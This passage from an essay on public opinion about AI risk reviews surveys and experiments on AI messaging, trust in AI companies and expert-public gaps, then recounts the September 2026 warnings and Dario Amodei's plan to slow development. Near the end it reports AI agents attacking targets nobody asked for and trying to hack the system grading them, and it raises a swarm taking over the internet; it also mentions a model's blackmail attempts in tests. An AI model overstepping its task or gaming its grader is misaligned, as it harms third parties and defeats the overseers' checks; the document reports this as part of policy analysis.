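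| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This makes sense, because someone who has already heard an argument has less to learn from hearing it again. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so a person whom Soares had just persuaded might have felt in hindsight that she had known very little. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

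The people at Soares's Harvard talk had chosen to hear about human extinction and already took the idea seriously. Before he spoke, 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a poll that year. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question about probability in 2023, their average was 16.2%. The Harvard audience started about 34 points higher, a gap more than five times as large as the change during the event. Part of the gap comes from the assumption that nobody would restrain the companies. Someone who put the risk at 70% without restraint and 10% with it, and thought the two scenarios equally likely, would put the overall risk at 40%.

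Kestin and Soares could match answers from the first and second surveys for only 89 people. Another 40 took only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they were unconvinced. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 people would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The survey had no comparison group of similar people who had missed the talk. Outside news is unlikely to explain a change over a single hour, but politeness is a plausible explanation. After listening to a speaker argue that AI will probably kill everyone, people may feel that they ought to give a higher number. The survey was anonymous, which would reduce this pressure but not remove it.

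The second survey came right after the event, and there was no later follow-up. Some people may later have found a good reply to Soares or stopped thinking about it.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, including the risk of social pressure. They also found that the share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence tended to rise more among people who had raised their estimates of the risk, and Kestin and Soares treat this as further evidence that people had really changed their beliefs. This evidence is weak because someone who gives a higher number out of politeness may also claim to be surer of it. Soares also gave the talk whose effect the study measured.

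A better test would not be much harder to run. The organisers could let 400 people apply for seats and draw lots to decide who came this week and who came next week. Both groups would answer the questions between the two talks, and the difference in their answers would be the effect of attending. The result would apply only to people who wanted to go, but that is a reasonable group to study for anyone planning more talks. To find out whether the effect lasts, the organisers would have to keep the second group waiting longer and survey everyone again before the second talk.

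### Jobs and children before extinction

Campaigners care whether a message makes people act as well as what it makes them believe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction are a poor way to get people to act. They surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

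The study used maximum difference scaling. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so they saw each message about three times. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. This avoids a common problem with ratings, where some people give everything a high score.

Jobs came first and children second. Messages about weapons did moderately well. Existential risk scored lowest, and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24. The mental health average was low mainly because of one message, in which an AI therapist leaves someone unsure what is real. People picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. With only three messages per theme, a badly written one can make the whole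 theme look unpopular.

These scores are also only relative, so one of the 18 messages would come last even if all of them made people more likely to sign a petition. The study had no comparison group that saw no messages, and nobody had to sign anything. So the result doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, who found that reading about extinction raises people's estimate of the danger. A person can come to believe that AI might end humanity and still find a message about her job a better reason to write to her representative.

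Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages are weak. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they remember information better when it relates to their own lives. Research on other subjects supports all three, but Trippenbach and colleagues admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these explain how people respond to warnings about AI.

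They also use Google search data. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the 2023 statement appeared but stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of a 16-year-old in California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. This evidence is suggestive, but people can worry about extinction without searching for that phrase, and interest after a news story often fades.

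People from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations wrote the paper, and they openly want enough public pressure to produce stricter laws. They think the risk of extinction is real. They plan to start with harms that people already care about and turn that concern into rules, such as safety tests and independent audits, that would also help prevent a catastrophe. Extinction risk finished last in their survey, and they had no obvious reason to want that result, which makes the ranking more believable. Their aims are a stronger reason for caution about the second half of the plan, turning concern into rules, for which the survey provides no evidence. They concede that a campaign about chatbots and children might produce only an age limit.

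In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the problem to politics. Job loss may therefore not produce the most action, even though it was the most compelling theme in the survey.

### Calling a machine kind, or a liar

Developers also affect what people believe through the words they use for their products. People anthropomorphize, or attribute human qualities to things that aren't human, with little prompting. In the 1940s the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving triangles and a circle, and most described characters who chased, fought and escaped. Similarly, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked for privacy while using his chatbot ELIZA.

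How a chatbot is described can change how people judge it. In a 2023 experiment, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT asked 310 people to talk to a chatbot that offered mental health support. They told some people that it had no motives, some that it was caring, and the rest that it was manipulative, but the chatbot was the same for all three groups. Of those told it was caring, 88% came to see it that way, while only 44% of those told it was manipulative believed that. The "caring" group also found the chatbot more trustworthy.

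The uneven result suggests that people accept a good description of a chatbot more easily than a bad one, at least when the chatbot is polite. A good description may also confirm itself, because someone who expects kindness is likely to write warmer messages, and a language model tends to answer in the same tone. The experiment covered one short conversation with technology that is now several years old, so it can't show whether months of daily use would override the first description.

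Chatbots have since become much more fluent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the habit of attributing human qualities to them and suggests the term "linguistic pareidolia" for it. Just as people with pareidolia see a face in a cloud, readers sense a mind behind sentences because they are coherent, emotional or written in the first person. Readers may do this even when they know that the writer is a program.

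The review separates agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as feeling pain. People attribute both to machines, and public descriptions of AI often blur the two. When a company reports that its model "schemed" in a test, it is making a claim about agency, but a reader may also picture resentment or fear. Even an ordinary verb can have a slight effect of this kind, because "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker.

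Descriptions of AI may not affect people the same way everywhere. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Spatola and co-authors on how people interpret scenes with robots. East Asian participants who more readily believed that objects have spirits were more likely to attribute thought to robots, but not emotion. Among Western participants, it was the reverse. A company that describes its chatbot as caring may therefore give East Asian and Western users different ideas of it.

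Freire and colleagues recommend describing what a system can actually do. "In 80 of 100 test runs, the model wrote a threatening email" is more informative than "the model turned to blackmail", and leaves readers less to guess. But plain mechanical language can also mislead if it makes a system that pursues goals over several days sound like a calculator. Freire and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to describe some systems in terms of goals and memory. Their review is selective, not a systematic count of experiments, so it is a better guide to why descriptions might matter than to how much they do.

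### The gap between insiders and everyone else

The effects of single messages look small compared with the differences between people who work on AI and people who don't. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. In 2026, Anthropic asked the public and its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published that October, reports the results.

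| Survey | Question | Experts or staff | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2024 | AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| | AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| | AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| | Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| | Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
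| | AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% (workers) |

McClain and colleagues invited Pew's experts from among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, including some on ethics and policy, so the experts were not mainly company spokespeople. The researchers could not weight the answers because nobody knows what a representative group of AI experts looks like. The experts also disagreed with one another. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, against 39% of those in the private sector. Among the men, 63% thought AI would be good for the country, against 36% of the women.

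The public was about as concerned as the experts about bias and false information, and majorities or near-majorities of both groups wanted more control over AI and feared that regulation would be too weak. The experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers, with 62% expecting fewer jobs for them, compared with 33% of the public. The two groups differed most on whether AI would benefit people, which is what companies have most reason to advertise.

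Many Americans think AI will damage abilities they value. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 53% of the 5,023 adults surveyed that June said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and half said it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the findings with the podcaster Robert Wiblin that September. Only 21% of Americans thought people were making too much of AI. Yam said a notable share of people mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001* when describing AI's risks in their own words, whereas she couldn't recall any film about a sinister smartphone.

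She also pointed out that people had chosen to use the internet, whereas they often can't tell when they are dealing with AI. In 1999, 62% of the people Pew asked said they liked having so much information available online. If this lack of choice is what bothers people about AI, more essays about cures for disease may not reassure them.

National opinion also barely moved between 2024 and the summer of 2026, while executives published a great deal about AI's dangers and benefits. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) put it at 52% in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The share had been 37% in 2021, before ChatGPT. The messages could still have changed readers' minds if too few people read them to affect the national figure, or if hopeful and alarming messages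 cancelled each other out.

Anthropic's survey helps explain where the gap in expectations comes from. It covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for software developers. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how quickly it would improve and how much time it saved. Among Americans who used AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The researchers also used each person's answers in an economic model to forecast US growth in 2030. The median forecast was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, and beliefs about time savings accounted for more of that difference than anything else.

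The researchers think the two groups have had different experiences of AI. That is plausible, but some of the gap must come from their jobs. Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own working hours by 2030, while American workers expected 28%. Many of the staff write software, which AI does well, and a nurse who gives a lower figure for her own job may have the same opinion of AI as they do. The question about a Nobel-level discovery doesn't depend on the respondent's job, and the gap there was still 52 points. People who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and those who work there have a financial interest in its success.

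A single survey can't separate these explanations. Anthropic could question new employees on their first day and again a year later to see how much their answers had changed. Other researchers could give a random half of the workers in an ordinary office the best available tools, with training, and three months later ask all the workers about 2030. If the half with the tools moved most of the way towards the answers of Anthropic's staff, experience with the tools would explain more of the gap than anything a company has published.

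Experience doesn't always lead insiders to expect much more from AI than the public does. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), experts predicted that 30% of American adults will use an AI companion every day by 2040, while the public predicted 20%. That gap is much smaller than the one on scientific discovery.

Sacher and colleagues also found that, among both staff and American workers, people who thought AI would take over more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in the two groups. If it also holds when people change their minds, a company that convinces the public its forecasts are right will also convince many people that they are going to lose their jobs.

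## Do developers' statements make people trust them more or less?

A company's forecasts can change what people expect only if people believe the company, and few Americans trust AI companies. For the first Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. The share was 19% for state and local governments, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

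Anthropic paid for the survey, but a company has little reason to invent such a low score for its own industry. It did have some reason to publish the score, since people who distrust AI companies are likely to favor compulsory independent testing of the most advanced models, one of the policy proposals Anthropic reminded readers of after the results.

### How much people trust AI companies

Other pollsters have found distrust too, but the figures depend heavily on the question. In February 2026 Pew Research Center, a non-profit, asked 5,119 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about six in ten had little or none. In the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026), 2% had a great deal of confidence, 6% had quite a bit and 25% had some. A journalist could defensibly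 report that either 8% or 33% of Americans have confidence in the companies, depending on whether "some" confidence counts.

The polls also cover different subjects. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, is about all businesses that use AI. Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, describes a poll of 1,088 people for the broadcaster CNBC about nine leaders. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* is about AI companies. The pollster Ipsos, whose results Stanford HAI reprints, asked people in 30 countries about personal data.

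| Survey | Sponsor | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, late 2025 | Anthropic | Trust AI companies to make decisions about AI | 15% do |
| US, February 2026 | Pew Research Center | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 33% have at least some |
| US, 2026 | Gallup and Bentley University | Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% have at least some |
| US, 2026 | CNBC | Trust nine AI leaders to act responsibly | Majorities distrust all nine |
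| Britain, 2026 | YouGov | Opinion of AI companies | Mostly negative |
| 30 countries, 2025 | Ipsos | Trust companies that use AI to protect personal data | 48% do |

*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons dislike the big AI companies, though YouGov found that tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular. In the United States, *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of the 198 business categories that the pollster Morning Consult tracks, after adjusting for how well people know each one.

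Americans seem to distrust AI companies more than people elsewhere do. Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* (2024) reports that 53% of people worldwide trusted AI companies in 2024, compared with 35% of Americans, according to the public-relations firm Edelman. But Americans are also unusually distrustful of their government. Only 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country that Stanford HAI lists, compared with a global average of 54% and 81% in Singapore. Some of their distrust of AI companies may therefore have little to do with what the companies have said.

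A 2023 survey supports the same conclusion. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 1,099 American adults and found that those who saw AI as more dangerous trusted AI companies less. The correlation was −0.39, so differences in perceived risk can account for about 15% of the differences in trust (0.39 × 0.39). Fear of AI may reduce trust in the companies, distrust of the companies may make AI seem more dangerous, or some people may be suspicious of both for other reasons. People who saw more danger also trusted governments less, which slightly favours the last explanation.

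Pew found that 59% of people had little or no confidence in AI companies in both August 2024 and February 2026. Between those surveys, Amodei published his essay on AI's dangers and predicted heavy job losses. This suggests that company leaders' warnings did not badly damage trust, although good news about AI could have offset their effect. Other pollsters did find a decline. Gallup found that trust in businesses fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among people under 30. Morning Consult found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025, although people kept using AI more.

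The CNBC poll allows a rough comparison between leaders who warn a lot about AI and leaders who don't. Distrust ranged from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, a software company that works with the military. About 75% of people distrusted Amodei, and just as many distrusted Sundar Pichai of Google, who says much less about danger. The poll can't establish whether warnings affect trust, because people may have been judging the companies, or leaders they barely knew.

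People's views of AI can also differ from their views of those who run it. By early October 2026, Americans were split almost evenly on AI itself, 46% to 45%, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Yet Johnson (2026) wrote that month in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters did not trust AI companies' leaders to act in society's interest.

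### Does the messenger matter?

People who distrust AI companies might ignore a claim from one that they would accept from someone else. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), published by the research institute IZA, reports an experiment that compared messengers, but none of them was a company.

The researchers randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text about AI and the environment, either a positive one about AI saving energy and cutting emissions or a negative one about AI using as much energy as whole countries. Half the texts named a scientist as the source, and half named a news outlet. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The average rating in the group that read nothing was 8.5, and the table shows how far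 each text moved the rating from that baseline.

| Text | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content moved opinions by 20 to 30 points, and the source changed that effect by at most 2 points. The source clearly affected only one of the many other answers, about whether people would prefer a fridge with AI, and one such result could easily be due to chance.

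A company might not have done equally well. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both sources relied on the same authority, and neither was selling AI. Readers might reasonably discount a claim by Google that AI saves energy, but they might also take a warning from Google more seriously than one from a journalist, because Google has less to gain from it.

People in the experiment who read the negative text also became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, while the positive text had no clear effect on that view. The positive text was mostly about energy in buildings, though, so readers may have seen it as less relevant to AI's broader effects.

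### Honesty or fear

There are two opposing predictions about how public trust changes when a company admits its technology is dangerous. One is that people will trust the company more, because a dishonest company would have kept quiet.

How much a company's admission of a fault should raise trust depends on how often secretive companies make such admissions too. Suppose half of all AI companies are candid and half are secretive. A candid company that finds a serious fault discloses it 80% of the time, and a secretive one does so 20% of the time. Someone who knows this and sees a company disclose a fault should raise the chance that it is candid from 50% to 80%. Now suppose that disclosing faults becomes a good way to attract customers, so secretive companies do it 70% of the time. The same disclosure then raises the chance only to 53%. If critics are right that developers' warnings are advertising,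 those warnings should therefore raise trust less.

The other prediction is that people will associate the danger with whoever mentions it. Andrew Ng's complaint in *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It* is based on this view.

Both predictions could be right, because trust has several parts. Researchers often distinguish competence (whether someone can do the job), integrity (whether they are honest) and benevolence (whether they care about the other person's interests). For example, a company that reports its model's attempts at blackmail may seem more honest but less able to control what it builds.

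Large companies don't yet acknowledge every AI risk. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examines which dangers the world's 100 largest companies acknowledge. Of those that build general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, 62% weapons and cyberattacks, and 46% fraud and scams. A panel of experts thought developers of general-purpose AI were primarily responsible for dealing with all three. A company that admits its models could help fraudsters therefore still differs from about half its peers. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 13 companies, in which case 62% would be eight companies.

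### The closest experiments

A direct test would require an AI developer to admit one of its own faults. The closest experiments used chatbots, articles about sweeteners, a fictional insurer and a fictional technology company.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, studied trust in chatbots as a source of health information. Of 500 American adults, 116 saw only the usual small print, "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first read cards that described specific risks and gave examples of bad answers. Everyone then looked at the same five conversations with a chatbot, on subjects such as arthritis and loneliness.

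Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 among people who saw only the small print and 2.73 among those who read the cards, a moderate effect of a little under half a standard deviation. Cards about health risks reduced trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining why the errors happen, for example that a chatbot generates its answers from probabilities, made no clear further difference.

People who had read the cards also thought the chatbots were less honest. But the cards came from researchers, not from the chatbots or their makers, so this result doesn't test whether disclosing risks makes a company seem more honest. The experiment shows that information about risk can reduce trust in a product. We don't yet know whether a company would lose less trust by providing that information itself.

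The evidence on admitting uncertainty comes from another field. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one confident, through a long chain of AI rewrites. The cautious text lost many of its hedges. Readers trusted the final versions 0.7 to 1.2 points more than the originals on a seven-point scale. This is consistent with the idea that hedging reduces trust, but trust in the confident text rose too, so smoother writing must explain part of the increase.

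Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) tested something close to ethics washing in *AI-washing*. They told 401 Americans that a fictional health insurer claimed either to use AI or not to use it, then revealed whether the claim was true. People judged the insurer more harshly when it had falsely denied using AI than when it had truthfully denied it. Falsely claiming to use AI did the insurer no more harm than truthfully claiming to. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla conclude that people feel more betrayed by concealment than by hype. If so, an AI developer would lose more trust by hiding a danger than by exaggerating a benefit.

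However, the answers that Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla recorded could have a simpler explanation. People may dislike both lies equally and also dislike the use of AI to handle insurance. Suppose they take off one point for lying and one for using AI. An insurer that falsely denies using AI loses two points, and an honest one that uses no AI loses none, so the gap is two. An insurer that falsely claims to use AI loses one point for lying, and an honest one that uses AI loses one point for using it, so there is no gap.

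An experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is closer to AI developers' work. People imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its most advanced model had experiences of its own. Among members of the public who were told nothing about safeguards, 42% supported the project. Support was 48% among those told the company had safeguards, a difference that could be due to chance, and 21% among those told it had none.

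People may already assume that a company takes basic precautions. If so, publishing a page of ethical principles would do little to increase their trust, but news that the company had ignored those principles could reduce it a lot. However, the experiment measured support for a project rather than trust in the company, and it focused more on the safeguards themselves than on what the company said about them.

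Surveys of what people say they want are weaker evidence. Euronews (2025) reported that only 24% of Europeans trusted companies that used advanced technologies without explaining why and how. We would also need the figure for companies that do explain to know whether explanations increase trust.

Researchers could test both predictions at once, using a case like the blackmail result. One group would read Anthropic's own account of it, a second would read that a journalist had uncovered it, and a third would read nothing. Everyone would then say whether they thought Anthropic was honest and could control its models, and whether they would rely on it. If the first group thought Anthropic more honest than the second did, but was less willing to rely on it than the third, candour would have helped its reputation for honesty while the danger still put people off.

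### Why airlines stopped advertising safety

In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, published in *Fortune* in August, Gioino (2026) argued that Amodei makes people think AI is unsafe by constantly linking Anthropic with safety.

Airlines learned early to avoid the subject of safety. Gioino cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s their advertisements left out mountains, night flights, large stretches of water and maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash. But in the 1980s, Pan Am advertised its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. According to Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, the bombing convinced the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

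Gioino contrasts this with a television advertisement in which Anthropic showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked, "Can AI be trusted?" Sam Altman said he first took the advertisement for satire. Gioino accepts that engineers, investors and corporate customers may see such warnings as a sign of diligence, but thinks the general public remembers the tombstones. This part of her argument is plausible, since the same message could well raise trust in one audience and lower it in another.

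The Pan Am story fits her argument less well. Pan Am told passengers it was secure, and the bombing made that claim look terrible, but Amodei mostly says AI is dangerous. Pan Am's experience is a better warning for a company that promises its AI is safe.

Airlines can also leave safety out of their advertisements because governments certify aircraft and independent investigators publish reports on crashes. AI has much less outside oversight of this kind, so if developers stopped discussing the dangers, the public would lose one of its main sources of information about them. In the 1930s, when flying was far more dangerous than it is now, the airlines' silence about safety helped ticket sales more than it helped passengers.

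Unlike an airline advertising to sell tickets, Amodei also wants governments to regulate AI. Brodeur and colleagues found that people who read the negative text about AI's energy use were more likely to support environmental rules for AI companies. A warning could therefore increase support for regulation and still make people trust Anthropic less.

Amodei replied to this kind of criticism on X, according to Gioino, writing that executives' talk of risk was not the reason for the public's negative view of AI. He blamed the industry for not yet delivering enough of the benefits it had promised, such as cures for diseases. Curing disease was Americans' most common hope in Anthropic's survey, with 48% putting it in their top three. But neither Gioino nor Amodei has evidence that isolates the cause of the public's negative view. An experiment could show people the television advertisement, a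 report of a real medical advance, or neither, and then ask how much they trust Anthropic.

### How accurate have company leaders been?

Whether people should believe developers depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts were. Simon's and Minsky's were off by decades, but today's company leaders have forecast much more accurately, at least over a short period.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, underestimated AI the most. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion by July. AI experts underestimated AI less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

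Todd had been more optimistic than most people, but he also guessed too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September.

Specialists and the public also differed when they forecast the same milestones for a panel that Stanford HAI describes. On questions about what AI would be able to do, they agreed only 9% of the time, and when they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. Someone who dismissed company leaders' forecasts as marketing in early 2025 would probably have been less accurate than someone who believed them.

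But anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate after 18 months of it. Unlike outsiders, leaders also see models before release and partly control their own products and prices, which affect revenue. These advantages make them worth listening to about next year's models, but help less when they talk about hospitals or the job market, where other people decide how quickly to use AI. Amodei's forecast that AI would write most software, for instance, came true at Anthropic well before it did at most other businesses.

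Accurate forecasts are also weak evidence that a company keeps its promises. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what companies had promised the White House. Nobody can score the most important warnings yet. A leader who correctly predicted a model's test results has shown that he understands how fast AI is improving. That is relevant to the risk of losing control of AI, but he could still be badly wrong about how likely such a loss is.

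### Deserved trust

Low trust in a company is a problem only if the company deserves more, though companies usually treat it as a problem to solve. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, notes that "incorrect" levels of trust can lead people to misuse a technology or to avoid it. Suppose a chatbot gives good answers to 95% of questions about healthy eating but only 60% of questions about mixing medicines. A user may poison herself by trusting its answers about medicines, or miss useful advice about food by distrusting it entirely.

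Among people who saw only the small print in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, those with the least understanding of chatbots trusted them the most. The cards reduced trust more among people who knew less about AI, which was probably an improvement. A company that judged the cards by whether they increased trust would have called them a failure. However, the cards did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot.

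Undeserved trust in a company can do wider harm by affecting politics. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support slowing AI development, even after accounting for how dangerous they thought AI was. This spares the country some unnecessary rules if the companies deserve that trust, but lets them escape needed checks if they don't. Even signs of trustworthiness can backfire. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which certificates for AI systems made people less vigilant and raised their trust in the systems before they used them.

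Much of what the public wants would reduce the need to take companies at their word. When Anthropic asked Americans what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put making companies legally liable for harm among their top three choices, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found that 89% of people supported an independent regulator able to enforce its decisions, according to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*. An inspector who could examine a company's models and publish the results would give people a better reason to trust the company than any essay by its chief executive. If the inspector found serious faults, people would be right to trust the company less.

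## What happened to public opinion after the warnings of September 2026?

Few Americans trusted AI companies even before September 2026, when several people who build AI said within days of one another that it might kill everyone. By early October, pollsters had run at least five national polls on AI, but only a few of the results can be compared with good earlier data.

### A week of warnings

The warnings began at OpenAI in early September, when Sam Altman and other company leaders said AI was entering a frightening phase that people might not be able to control, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

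On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed "it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He denied that this was marketing and said that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports his complaint that Anthropic thought itself the only responsible laboratory and was therefore racing to build superintelligence first.

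Two people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction, or something about as bad, could come in the next few years.

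The posts were alarming but hard to assess. Coxon mostly reported what other people believed, and Hubinger gave a probability without explaining how he reached it. VandeHei and Allen called the warnings vague and impossible to validate, though they had talked to dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened. They also pointed out that nobody was describing an imminent threat.

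Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Two days later President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

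### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. He feared that this process, left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

Amodei's second reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models that summer. By his account, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that milder incidents had happened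 at other companies, including Anthropic.

Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not deceive people or act independently in any coherent way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had models that misbehaved in revealing ways, and he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

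He did not want companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives an outside team, such as one from the testing organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
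2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some agreements of this kind would be legally difficult and would need the government's support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

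The first step alone would not slow anything down. Evaluators can tell the public whether a company is keeping to a limit, but someone has to set the limit first, which depends on the second step.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, and govern the overall pace of progress. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry.

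Amodei still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first. But he took two positions that could cost Anthropic money. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that US states could exceed, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

### Support, rejection and disbelief

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about state laws and lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) was much less impressed by Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy, which is to lead the industry and pull competitors towards safer practices. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the same practices. Mowshowitz liked the trick, but he objected that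 a company has to race towards superintelligence to lead like this, which encourages others to race too. He also thought even Anthropic's safety standards were "woefully inadequate".

Mowshowitz also complained that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. The criticism is fair, especially since Hubinger had said two months earlier that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence.

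In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but still distrusted the plan. The Pentagon rejected the call to slow down. The computer scientist Cal Newport objected that nobody can yet build the systems Amodei fears.

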